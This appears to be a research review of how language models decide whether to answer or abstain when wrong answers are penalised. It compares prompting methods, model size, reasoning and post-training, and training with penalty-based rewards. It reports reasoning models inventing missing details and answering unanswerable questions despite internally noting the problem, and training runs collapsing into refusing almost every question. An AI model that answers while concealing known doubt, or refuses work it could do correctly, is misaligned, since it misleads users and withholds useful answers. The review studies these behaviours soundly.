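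GPT-4o abstained more on GPQA as the penalty rose, so abstention does not always stay flat on reasoning questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* attributes that rise to difficulty, but the curves in RiskEval were nearly flat on Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder than GPQA, so difficulty alone does not explain the conflicting results. None of these experiments gave the same models both prompts on both sets of questions, so they cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effects of the models and the questions.

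## Whether models can apply a threshold when told their chance of being right

A model's abstention rate may stay flat as the penalty rises because the model overestimates its chance of being right, so its estimates exceed even a strict threshold. In that case, the remedy is better estimates. The model may instead have reasonable estimates but fail to compare them with the threshold, in which case the remedy is help with the decision.

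An experimenter can separate poor probability estimates from a failure to apply the threshold by giving the model the probability. If the prompt assigns an answer a 70% chance of being right, the model should give that answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. If its decision stays the same, poor estimates cannot be the reason, because the model did not need to make any. None of the prompts described so far supplied the probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* stated the threshold and told the model to rate its answer first, but the model still had to produce the rating.

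### Six scoring rules on the same questions

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The questions, each with four options, came from MedQA, GPQA and MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal (always 0), and told the model to score as high as possible. The model reasoned in writing before choosing an option or refusing.

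The researchers call a scoring rule low-risk if a random guess gains points on average, and high-risk if it loses them. Under a low-risk rule, a model should never abstain, however unsure it is. They also included a rule under which a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so answering can never score higher than abstaining.

A longer version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, submitted to a 2026 conference, gives the abstention rates of three models on GPQA. The last column covers a bet described below.

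| Points for right / wrong | Threshold (t) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | All three, on the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 / −1 | 0.11 | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0–5% |
| 4 / −1 | 0.2 | 4% | 6% | 5% | 2–8% |
| 1 / −4 | 0.8 | 4% | 16% | 4% | 98–100% |
| 1 / −8 | 0.89 | 6% | 22% | 5% | 97–100% |
| 0 / −1 | 1 | 7% | 42% | 6% | 93–99% |

All three models abstained more on GPQA as the rules became harsher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more than the others. They also made mistakes, declining a few questions under the low-risk rules and answering 58% to 94% of the questions when they had nothing to gain by answering.

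Overconfidence does not easily explain the last row. A correct answer there earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so even a model that is 99% sure should abstain. Answering is as good as abstaining only if the model is completely certain, and GPT-4o got about 48% of these questions wrong when it had to answer them all. The results under the extreme rules therefore suggest that, even on ordinary questions, something besides poor confidence estimates keeps models from abstaining.

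The researchers then read 100 of the replies. Only four calculated an expected score, all correctly. The other 96 weighed the risk in words. In one reply, a model put its confidence at 0.95 and decided that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed a gain of 1. But answering would have had an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55.

### A bet with known odds

Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a bet, so that the model needed neither knowledge nor an estimate of its confidence. One of four identical boxes contains a prize, and the model can open a box or decline, with the same points at stake. They wrote 100 versions, some with temple doors or face-down cards instead of boxes.

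The models now abstained almost every time under the high-risk rules and rarely under the others. In a sample of 100 replies, 95 included a calculation of the expected score. The models evidently could do the calculation, but seldom did it when they also had a science question to answer.

The bet is an easy test of whether models can compare a probability with a threshold, though, because the chance of winning is always 25% and most of the thresholds are far from it. A model could make the right choice in every row of the table by declining whenever the possible loss exceeded the prize. The calculations in the replies suggest that the models did more than this, but the bet doesn't test whether they would accept an 85% chance at a threshold of 0.8 and decline it at 0.9.

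Models also differ in how well they handle gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of an agent that maximises its expected payoff. Reasoning models came close to that standard. Conversational models did much worse, and their choices were affected by the order of the options and by whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses.

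### Splitting the decision into three requests

Wu and colleagues also tried to get models to use expected scores on real questions. In a method called prompt chaining, they sent three separate requests. They first asked for an answer, without mentioning points. They then showed the model its answer and asked for its confidence. Finally, they gave it the question, answer, confidence and scoring rule, and asked whether to answer or refuse. The model therefore had a probability in the prompt when it made its decision, but it had estimated that probability itself.

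The table shows results on GPQA at λ = 8. Scores are points per question, and always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Score, one prompt with the scoring rule | Score, three requests | Replies with an expected-score calculation, three requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.21 | −0.05 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.50 | −0.41 | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | −4.27 | −0.97 | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −3.62 | −1.18 | 19% |
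| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.72 | −2.13 | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −4.51 | −3.13 | 16% |

All six models scored higher with three requests than with the single prompt, on all three tests and at penalties of both 4 and 8. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved on GPQA. But at a penalty of 8, only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above zero, and only on MMLU and MedQA.

Having models write down a confidence before deciding barely improved their average score when it was done within a single prompt. When Wu and colleagues put the same three steps into one prompt, the average GPQA score at λ = 8 was −3.43, compared with −3.47 without the steps. Models calculated an expected score in only 9% of replies, compared with 50% when the steps were separate requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, calculating one in half of its replies. The researchers suggest that models have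 trouble following several instructions at once.

A model can score higher at a high penalty by comparing its confidence with the threshold or by abstaining more under every rule. Comparing its scores at different penalties helps to distinguish the two. With three requests, GPT-4o scored −1.12 on GPQA at λ = 4 and −0.05 at λ = 8. Given its accuracy, it must have answered at least 28 questions per hundred wrongly at λ = 4 and at most 7 at λ = 8, a drop of about three-quarters or more. Under the single prompt, the same increase in penalty raised its abstention rate only from 4% to 6%. The large drop with three requests would make sense if many of the model's stated confidences lay between the two thresholds, 0.8 and 0.89.

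GPT-4o mini improved in a different way, as its gains at high penalties probably came largely from abstaining more often regardless of the scoring rule. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, it should have answered every question, but its score with three requests implies that it withheld at least 45% of the GPQA answers it would have got right. Few of its replies calculated an expected score, which also fits this explanation. Using three requests also lowered the six models' average score under both low-risk rules. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering a refusal option when guessing is expected to gain points.

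The confidence figure this method relies on may mainly reflect the model's readiness to stand behind its answer, rather than the probability that the answer is right. Kumaran found this pattern in nearly every case, even when the choice between answering and abstaining was worded neutrally. But the models gave their confidence before they saw any scoring rule, so this cannot explain why GPT-4o decided so differently at penalties of 4 and 8.

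### A stated probability next to the model's own answer

Moon told each of the 12 small open checkpoints the probability that its answer was correct. For each of 50 questions, the prompt included the question, the answer the model had given when told never to abstain, and the probability that this answer was correct, from 20% to 95%. It also gave the scoring rule at a threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. The model had to choose between two letters, one for giving the answer and one for abstaining. Moon recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter, averaged over both orders of the two options.

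The responsiveness score measures how much a stricter threshold changes the decision in the cases where it should. At stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. At 20% and 40% it should abstain at both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer at both. Moon took the average fall in the probability of answering in the cases where the decision should change, then subtracted the average fall in the others. The subtraction removes the effect of any general reluctance to answer that a strict-sounding rule might cause. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

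The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and answer and told the model only that it had a candidate answer to a quiz question.

A model can use the threshold and still score low, because switching gradually between answering and abstaining lowers its score even if it switches around the right probabilities. Moon therefore also estimated each model's effective threshold, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The table shows the final version of each model family.

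| Model | Score, own answer shown | Score, no question | Effective threshold at t = 0.5 | Effective threshold at t = 0.9 | Weight on the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.093 | 0.155 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.053 | 0.479 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.035 | 0.177 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

OLMo 3's effective threshold rose by only 13 points when the stated threshold rose by 40. The fitted curves predict that, when told its answer has an 80% chance of being right, OLMo 3 would answer about 76% of the time at t = 0.5, where it should always answer under the rule, and 64% of the time at t = 0.9, where it should never answer. A model that switched from abstaining to answering about as gradually as OLMo 3, but around the stated thresholds, would score about 0.22. OLMo 2's effective thresholds mean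 little because its decisions hardly depended on the stated probability.

### Models that keep their own opinion

The last column of that table gives Moon's estimates of how much each model's decision depended on the stated probability rather than its own judgement of whether the answer was true. A weight of 1 means that only the stated probability counted, and 0.5 means that both counted equally. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were close to 0.5, which complicates the result because their decisions still depended partly on their own judgement.

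This can justify a low score only if the model's own estimate is extreme. Suppose a model averages the two probabilities on the log-odds scale, which Moon used for this estimate. If the prompt gives 60% and the model's own estimate is 99.9%, the combined figure is about 97%, and the model should answer even at t = 0.9. If its own estimate is 90%, the combined figure is about 79%, and the model should still answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9.

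Tulu 3 may well have been that certain, since it stated at least 90% confidence in 99% of its answers. It also scored far higher when there was no answer to have an opinion about. However, strong opinions cannot explain why its effective threshold fell as the rule became stricter. They also hardly explain OLMo 3's small response, because that model relied almost entirely on the stated probability. OLMo 3's response is the best evidence in this test of a failure to apply the threshold, although Moon cautions that the design cannot exclude other causes.

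### Two models that respond to a supplied probability

Of the other open models Moon tested, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, on 20 questions each. Both clearly used the threshold when the prompt supplied a probability. But when they answered questions with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, Qwen3-14B's abstention rose by only 3.4 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, and Phi-4's by only 2.6.

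The idea that these models can compare their chance of being right with a threshold, but estimate that chance poorly, could explain only some of Qwen3-14B's results. Without the "I abstain" line, the model declined 19% of questions at both thresholds. It stated at least 90% confidence in 87% of its answers, so it had few answers to reconsider when the rule became stricter. But poor estimates cannot explain why, with the line, it declined about two-thirds of the questions despite that confidence.

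Qwen3-14B also had better information about whether it was right than its stated confidence suggests. When Moon asked it whether each of its answers was true, the probability it gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The problem is more likely that it did not use this information to apply the threshold when it had to answer and decide whether to abstain in the same reply. However, a sample of 20 questions is small, and success at choosing between two letters may not carry over to writing an answer.

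### Comparison without a good estimate

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that abstention rates stay flat as the penalty rises only because models estimate their chance of being right poorly. Models failed to respond properly to the threshold even when their own estimates should not have mattered, and they did better when the decision was separate from answering a real question. The commercial models could also do the arithmetic, so their difficulty is in using it while answering.

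Models can sometimes make the comparison even with a question in view. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw the question and their answer in the last of the three requests, and still calculated an expected score in 98% of replies on GPQA. They could write out their reasoning, while Moon's models had to reply with a single letter. Moon's models were also much smaller, and neither study varied size and reasoning separately, so either could explain the difference. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tested whether models act on a prediction or pass the case to a human, found that stating the costs affected decisions only when models used extended thinking.

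A similar gap appears in a task with no option to abstain. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its activations, and its preferences from its moves. After reasoning, its moves lost less value relative to the best move under those beliefs (0.27, down from 0.47), even though the decoded beliefs had become less precise. The measure is rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

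Comparing confidence with the threshold more reliably does not correct errors in the confidence estimates. On GPQA, the confidence that models gave in the three-request method differed from their actual accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. This is why GPT-4o calculated expected scores in nearly every reply at λ = 8 but still scored slightly worse than if it had declined every question. The same errors remain when a program applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence, as Wang and colleagues had it do.

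## How model size, reasoning and post-training change the response

Moon's small open models did not abstain more as the threshold rose, while most of the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did. The frontier models are larger, reason before answering and had different post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Any of these differences could explain the result. The best way to separate them is to compare related models that answered the same prompts in the same study.

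### Larger and smaller models of the same family

Moon tested three such pairs. Two pair a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with a 32-billion-parameter one, and the third pairs the 8-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen3. The table gives their abstention rates when the prompt stated the scoring rule without the "I abstain" line. The last column gives the responsiveness score from the test that supplied the probability of being right. A score of 1 means the model followed the threshold exactly, and 0 means it ignored the threshold.

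| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Score at t = 0.75 | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% | −23 | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% | −7 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 5% | 6% | 5% | −80 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 36% | 37% | 33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 8% | 6% | 5% | −96 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% | −50 | 0.46 |

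*Scores are points per hundred questions on the penalty scale.*

The larger model scored higher in all three families. It declined more questions overall than the smaller model in the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 pairs, but fewer in the OLMo 3 pair. Larger models were hardly better at adjusting to a stricter rule. None of the six models abstained noticeably more at 0.9 than at 0.5, though OLMo 3.1 32B stayed level as the rule became stricter, while OLMo 3 7B abstained less.

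With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, abstention between those thresholds changed by 0.8, 0.6 and 3.4 points in the larger models and by 0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 points in the smaller ones. Abstention rose more in the larger model each time, but the differences are tiny compared with the 40-point rise in the threshold.

Size made more difference when the prompt supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B's responsiveness was three times that of Qwen3-8B, and OLMo 2 went from almost no response to a modest one as size increased. The larger models were therefore better at comparing a given probability with a threshold, but this improvement did not carry over to deciding whether to answer a question themselves.

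These pairs differ in more than size. OLMo 3.1 is a later release than OLMo 3, and Moon ran both 32B models with their weights compressed to 8 bits. Compressing OLMo 3 7B the same way lowered its abstention by about 3 points and its score by about 10 points per hundred questions. If compression had a similar effect on the 32B models, it lowered their scores too, so it cannot explain why they scored higher.

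### A good score with a flat response

OLMo 2 32B is the only one of the six models to beat the always-abstain baseline at t = 0.75. Its score implies that about 88% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 54% for OLMo 2 7B. It was also better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When Moon asked each model whether its answers were true, the 32B model scored 0.82 on this measure and the 7B model scored 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

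The model used that information about as well as Moon's program would have. At a penalty of 3, the model scored 33 points per hundred questions, and the program, which applied the threshold to the model's own judgement of each answer, would have scored about 30. But the model declined roughly the same share of questions at every threshold, and that share happened to suit a penalty of 3. If 88% of its answers were still right at a penalty of 9, where breaking even takes 90%, it would have lost about 13 points per hundred questions.

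Adding the "I abstain" line removed most of its gain. The model then declined 98% of the questions and scored about 1 point per hundred.

RiskEval tests a similar pair, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which OpenAI sells as a larger and a smaller version of one model. At penalties of 10 and above, Wang and colleagues measured an average normalised utility on Humanity's Last Exam of −0.537 for GPT-5-mini and −0.688 for GPT-5-nano. On GPQA Diamond, the averages were −0.181 for GPT-5-mini and −0.274 for GPT-5-nano. The two models scored nearly the same on the easy arithmetic of GSM8K. These averages reflect both accuracy and abstention, so a model that can answer more questions correctly could score higher without being more sensitive to the penalty.

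Model size also made little difference in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline questions that have no answer. The benchmark has more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on these questions. No prompt in the benchmark states a penalty, so this result concerns how often models abstain in general, not how much more they abstain as the penalty rises.

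### DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning

RiskEval has the cleanest comparison of reasoning because Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning under the same prompts. The table shows averages over penalties of 10 and above. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that fit the model's stated confidence, and the last column shows what a program would have scored by applying the threshold to that confidence.

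| Test | Reasoning | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Utility, own decisions | Utility, stated confidence thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | 0.847 | 0.181 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | 0.761 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 0.892 | 0.241 | −0.178 | −0.001 |
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 0.826 | 0.160 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
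| GSM8K | No | 0.992 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.979 | 0.783 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

With reasoning, the model achieved higher utility on all three tests, but its decisions matched its stated confidence less often. Both changes can happen even if the model answers just as often. Suppose two versions of a model each answer all of 100 hard questions at λ = 10, where the confidence threshold for answering is 0.909. The version without reasoning gets 11 right. It states a confidence of 0.95 on 20 answers and 0.82 on the other 80, so only 20% of its decisions are consistent. The version with reasoning gets 29 right, and its stated confidence is closer to its accuracy, at 0.95 on 10 answers and 0.74 on the other 90. Only 10% of its decisions are consistent, because more of its answers fall below the threshold. Its normalised utility is still higher, at −0.62 compared with −0.80, because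 it makes fewer mistakes.

The invented numbers are close to the real ones for Humanity's Last Exam, and the published averages suggest that the explanation is roughly right too. Together, the confidence, calibration and utility figures imply that DeepSeek was correct on roughly 11% to 20% of the questions it answered without reasoning and 29% to 38% with it, and that both versions answered at least about 85% of the questions. At these penalties, a model with that accuracy should have declined nearly all the questions.

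Reasoning therefore improved the answers and the confidence estimates much more than the decision to abstain. A program applying the threshold to these estimates would have lost only 0.033 with reasoning, compared with 0.115 without it, but the model did not use the better estimates when deciding whether to abstain.

### Two reasoning models from the OLMo 3 family

Moon's two reasoning models, OLMo 3 Think and OLMo 3 RL-Zero General, answered short factual questions under the same rule. RL-Zero General learned to reason through reinforcement learning on the base model, without the usual earlier training stages. The table compares each with OLMo 3 7B, the ordinary instruction-following model, on the same questions.

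| Model | Questions | Abstention, no rule | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think | 100 | 21% | 35% | 38% | −43 | −198 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100 | 11% | 69% | 73% | −29 | −83 |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero General | 200 | 18% | 20% | 16% | −73 | −311 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 200 | 14% | 70% | 72% | −12 | −62 |

*Scores are points per hundred questions on the penalty scale.*

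Neither reasoning model, Think or RL-Zero General, clearly abstained more at the stricter threshold. The 95% interval for the change in abstention rate runs from −6 to +12 points for Think and from −7 to 0 for RL-Zero General. Adding the rule also changed both models' abstention rates much less than OLMo 3 7B's. RL-Zero General's rate rose by 2 points, while OLMo 3 7B's rose by 56 on the same questions.

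A sample of 100 questions does not reliably show how abstention changes with the penalty. OLMo 3 7B's abstention rose by 4 points on the 100 questions in the table, but fell by 2 points between the same thresholds on the larger set of 500.

Counting Think's unfinished replies as wrong answers instead of abstentions would lower its scores to −94 and −396.

Unlike DeepSeek, Think did not score higher than its counterpart without reasoning. The type of question is one likely reason, because reasoning can help a model work through a science problem but cannot supply a birthplace it never learned. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the share of questions Think answered correctly was 13 percentage points lower than its base model's, partly because of the unfinished replies. The comparison is also less controlled than the one with DeepSeek, because Think and OLMo 3 7B differ in their training,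 not only in the mode they run in.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training cut correct abstention by 24% on average.

The drop extended to mathematics and science, where the training had made the models more accurate. The researchers deleted information needed to solve problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and then solved the resulting problem.

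Increasing s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same in one set of problems and fell in another. DeepSeek R1 Distill behaved similarly, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers, so the models often raised a problem with the question and then answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognise that a problem cannot be solved but do not say so.

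Part of the drop could come from how Kirichenko and colleagues ran the test. When a model used up its reasoning allowance, they made it begin its final answer, which may push a reasoning model towards answering rather than abstaining.

The benchmark does not vary the penalty for wrong answers, so it cannot show whether reasoning training changes how much abstention rises with the penalty. The result does make it less likely that frontier models respond to penalties simply because reasoning makes models more cautious in general.

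### Supervised, preference-tuned and final checkpoints

Developers usually post-train a model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The OLMo and Tulu developers then added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. SmolLM3's final version is a merge of several models. Moon tested a checkpoint from each stage and got these results at t = 0.75.

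| Family | Abstention, supervised → preference → final | Score, supervised → preference → final | Questions with a reversal, supervised → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48% → 70% → 70% | −79 → −28 → −23 | 30% → 40% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% → 6% → 5% | −58 → −42 → −48 | 9% → 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% → 3% → 5% | −92 → −80 → −80 | 1% → 3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% → 12% → 10% | −108 → −94 → −88 | 8% → 8% |

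*Scores are points per hundred questions on the penalty scale. Reversals are counted across all five thresholds.*

Preference tuning raised the score in every family, most in OLMo 3. Some of OLMo 3's gain came from answering fewer questions. If the supervised checkpoint had declined extra questions at random until it was declining 70% of them, its score would have risen from −79 to about −46. The preference-tuned checkpoint reached −28, so the answers it gave were also more accurate. However, reversals were more common in the later checkpoints, partly because these abstained more.

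The responsiveness score rose between the supervised and final checkpoints in all four families, but the average rose only from 0.02 to 0.05. OLMo 3 improved the most. When the stated threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability at which OLMo 3 switched to answering rose by 7 points for the supervised checkpoint and 13 points for the final one, both far below the required 40.

Preference tuning also made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The average probability they gave to their chosen option rose by about 9 points, while accuracy barely changed. Their scores under a penalty nevertheless improved. Moon's explanation is that preference tuning pushed the probabilities towards the extremes without much changing their order, so the models could still tell their better answers from their worse ones about as well as before.

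The two studies disagree about the effect of the last stage, reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the same Tulu 3 checkpoints and found that supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning mostly improved abstention on unanswerable questions, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers made it worse. They suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers affects how a model handles uncertainty. In Moon's test, Tulu 3 abstained so rarely under the plain rule that a drop would have been hard to see. With the "I abstain" line, its abstention rate fell from 92% after supervised fine-tuning to 70% after preference tuning, then rose to 76% after reinforcement learning.

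The same training stage can make a model abstain less on unanswerable questions and slightly more on ordinary ones. Moon treats the comparisons between stages as observational, partly because the four training recipes are related. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 use nearly the same recipe, so they provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Related commercial models differ most in how often they abstain when the prompt doesn't mention scoring. Kalai and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA with a prompt that told the models never to abstain.

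| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini had scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy because it abstained so often, but with the instruction it scored slightly higher.

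GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Without the instruction, about 43% of its answers were right. With the instruction, it answered another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Still, 43% is below the 50% accuracy needed to break even at a penalty of 1, so GPT-5-mini would have had to abstain even more under that rule.

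Both are small OpenAI models that reason before answering, so neither reasoning nor an obvious difference in size explains the gap. A change in post-training is the most plausible cause, although Kalai and colleagues did not test this. The comparison also does not measure how abstention changes as the penalty rises. An order never to abstain changed GPT-5-mini's behaviour drastically, but the model did not respond to a hundredfold rise in the penalty in the experiment by Zong and colleagues.

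### The newest models tested

The newest flagship models tested are Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Kalai and colleagues queried in February 2026. The newest model in RiskEval is Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025. Kim and Jung tested the later Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it is a small model, and they raised the penalty only from 0.5 to 2 points. Ling and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano without any penalty. None of these experiments shows how flagship models released since spring 2026 respond to a rising penalty.

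According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. If the model isn't told about this penalty, the score shows how well its usual caution suits a penalty of 1, but not whether it would change its behaviour if told.

Higher scores from newer models would not show that they abstain more as the penalty rises. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model that answers every question regardless of the penalty and gets 95% right still earns 50 points per 100 questions. Testing whether the newest models respond to the penalty therefore requires questions hard enough to leave them unsure, asked at several penalties, with the abstention rate reported at each.

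## Whether training can make abstention follow the stated penalty

If stating the penalty in the prompt changes abstention too little, developers can try training the model with a reward that includes the penalty. Some researchers train a separate model for each penalty, so a medical service and a quiz app would use different models. Others train a single model to adjust its abstention to the penalty stated in its prompt. Only the second approach would teach a model to respond to a stated penalty in the sense tested so far, because a model trained with only one penalty does not have to use the stated figure.

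### How the reward works

*Honesty over Accuracy* uses the scoring rule as its training reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. The threshold rule therefore maximizes expected reward.

No one shows the model this rule. The model writes several replies to the same question, and a program scores them. The training algorithm then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

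Suppose a model writes eight replies to one question, of which five are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions. At λ = 1, the average reward is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Abstaining earns 0, which is below average, so training makes it less likely. At λ = 10, the average is (5 − 10)/8 = −0.625, so abstaining is above average and becomes more likely. The model got five of its six answers right (83%), which is above the 50% threshold for answering at λ = 1 but below the 91% threshold at λ = 10. In both cases, the reward pushes the model towards the correct decision under the threshold rule.

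### One model for each penalty

The researchers first trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth. The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Copies trained with penalties from 1 to 5 got only a few per cent wrong, and they declined 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

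They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| λ in training | Threshold (t) | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

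Abstention rises at every step, and wrong answers fall from 11.4% to 2.75%. The researchers chose which version of each model to report by its score on these same problems, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

The models mostly abstained on the right problems. The λ = 1 model declined 154 of the 2,538 problems most of the time, and the λ = 0 model got only 34% of those right, compared with 88.5% overall. The λ = 10 model was much less selective, declining 878 problems most of the time, and the λ = 0 model got 75% of those right. Breaking even at λ = 10 takes 91% accuracy, so declining all 878 was still better than answering them all, but a model with better estimates of its chances could have answered many of them.

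Abstention rose more steeply with the penalty when models were trained on medical exam questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered every question when trained at λ = 0, 54% at λ = 1, 21% at λ = 2 and 7% at λ = 5. Before this training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 hardly changed the model's abstention rate, which went from 6.6% to 5.9%.

These model families show that training can produce nearly any level of caution, but not that any one model would change its behaviour if the prompt stated a different penalty.

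### When caution becomes collapse

Refusing almost every question can be the correct policy. The medical model trained at λ = 10 declined 99.6% of the questions, but answering at that penalty would have required 91% confidence. Even the λ = 5 model, which answered only 7% of the questions, fell short of that threshold, getting 87% of those right.

That justification does not apply to the puzzle model trained at λ = 20. Under a penalty of 20, the λ = 10 model scored 0.56 points per puzzle, while the model trained for that penalty scored 0. Training had missed a much better policy that a model of the same size could learn.

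In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give a way to predict when this will happen. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The prompt allowed "I don't know" but did not mention the penalty. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so an average answer broke even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Above this critical penalty, answering loses points on average, and training at first pushes the model towards abstaining.

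| Penalty relative to the critical one | λ | Threshold (t) | Abstention after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times (two runs) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 4 times (two runs) | 9.38 | 0.90 | at least 99% in both |

In the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model still answered 94% of the problems, although its average answer lost points at the start. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, the penalty makes the model answer less often while practice makes its answers more accurate, so the outcome depends on whether answering starts to gain points before the model stops doing it. In that run, the model needed an accuracy of about 75% to gain points on average, and it passed that within 40 steps. At four times the critical penalty, it needed 90%, but its accuracy had reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other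 when it stopped answering, between steps 40 and 80.

Both of those runs ended up declining even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Under the threshold rule, they should have answered these. The runs with low penalties made the opposite mistake, answering most of the problems where their chance of being right was below the threshold. Abstention therefore jumped from 6% to 99% between two penalties, rather than rising gradually as it did on MATH.

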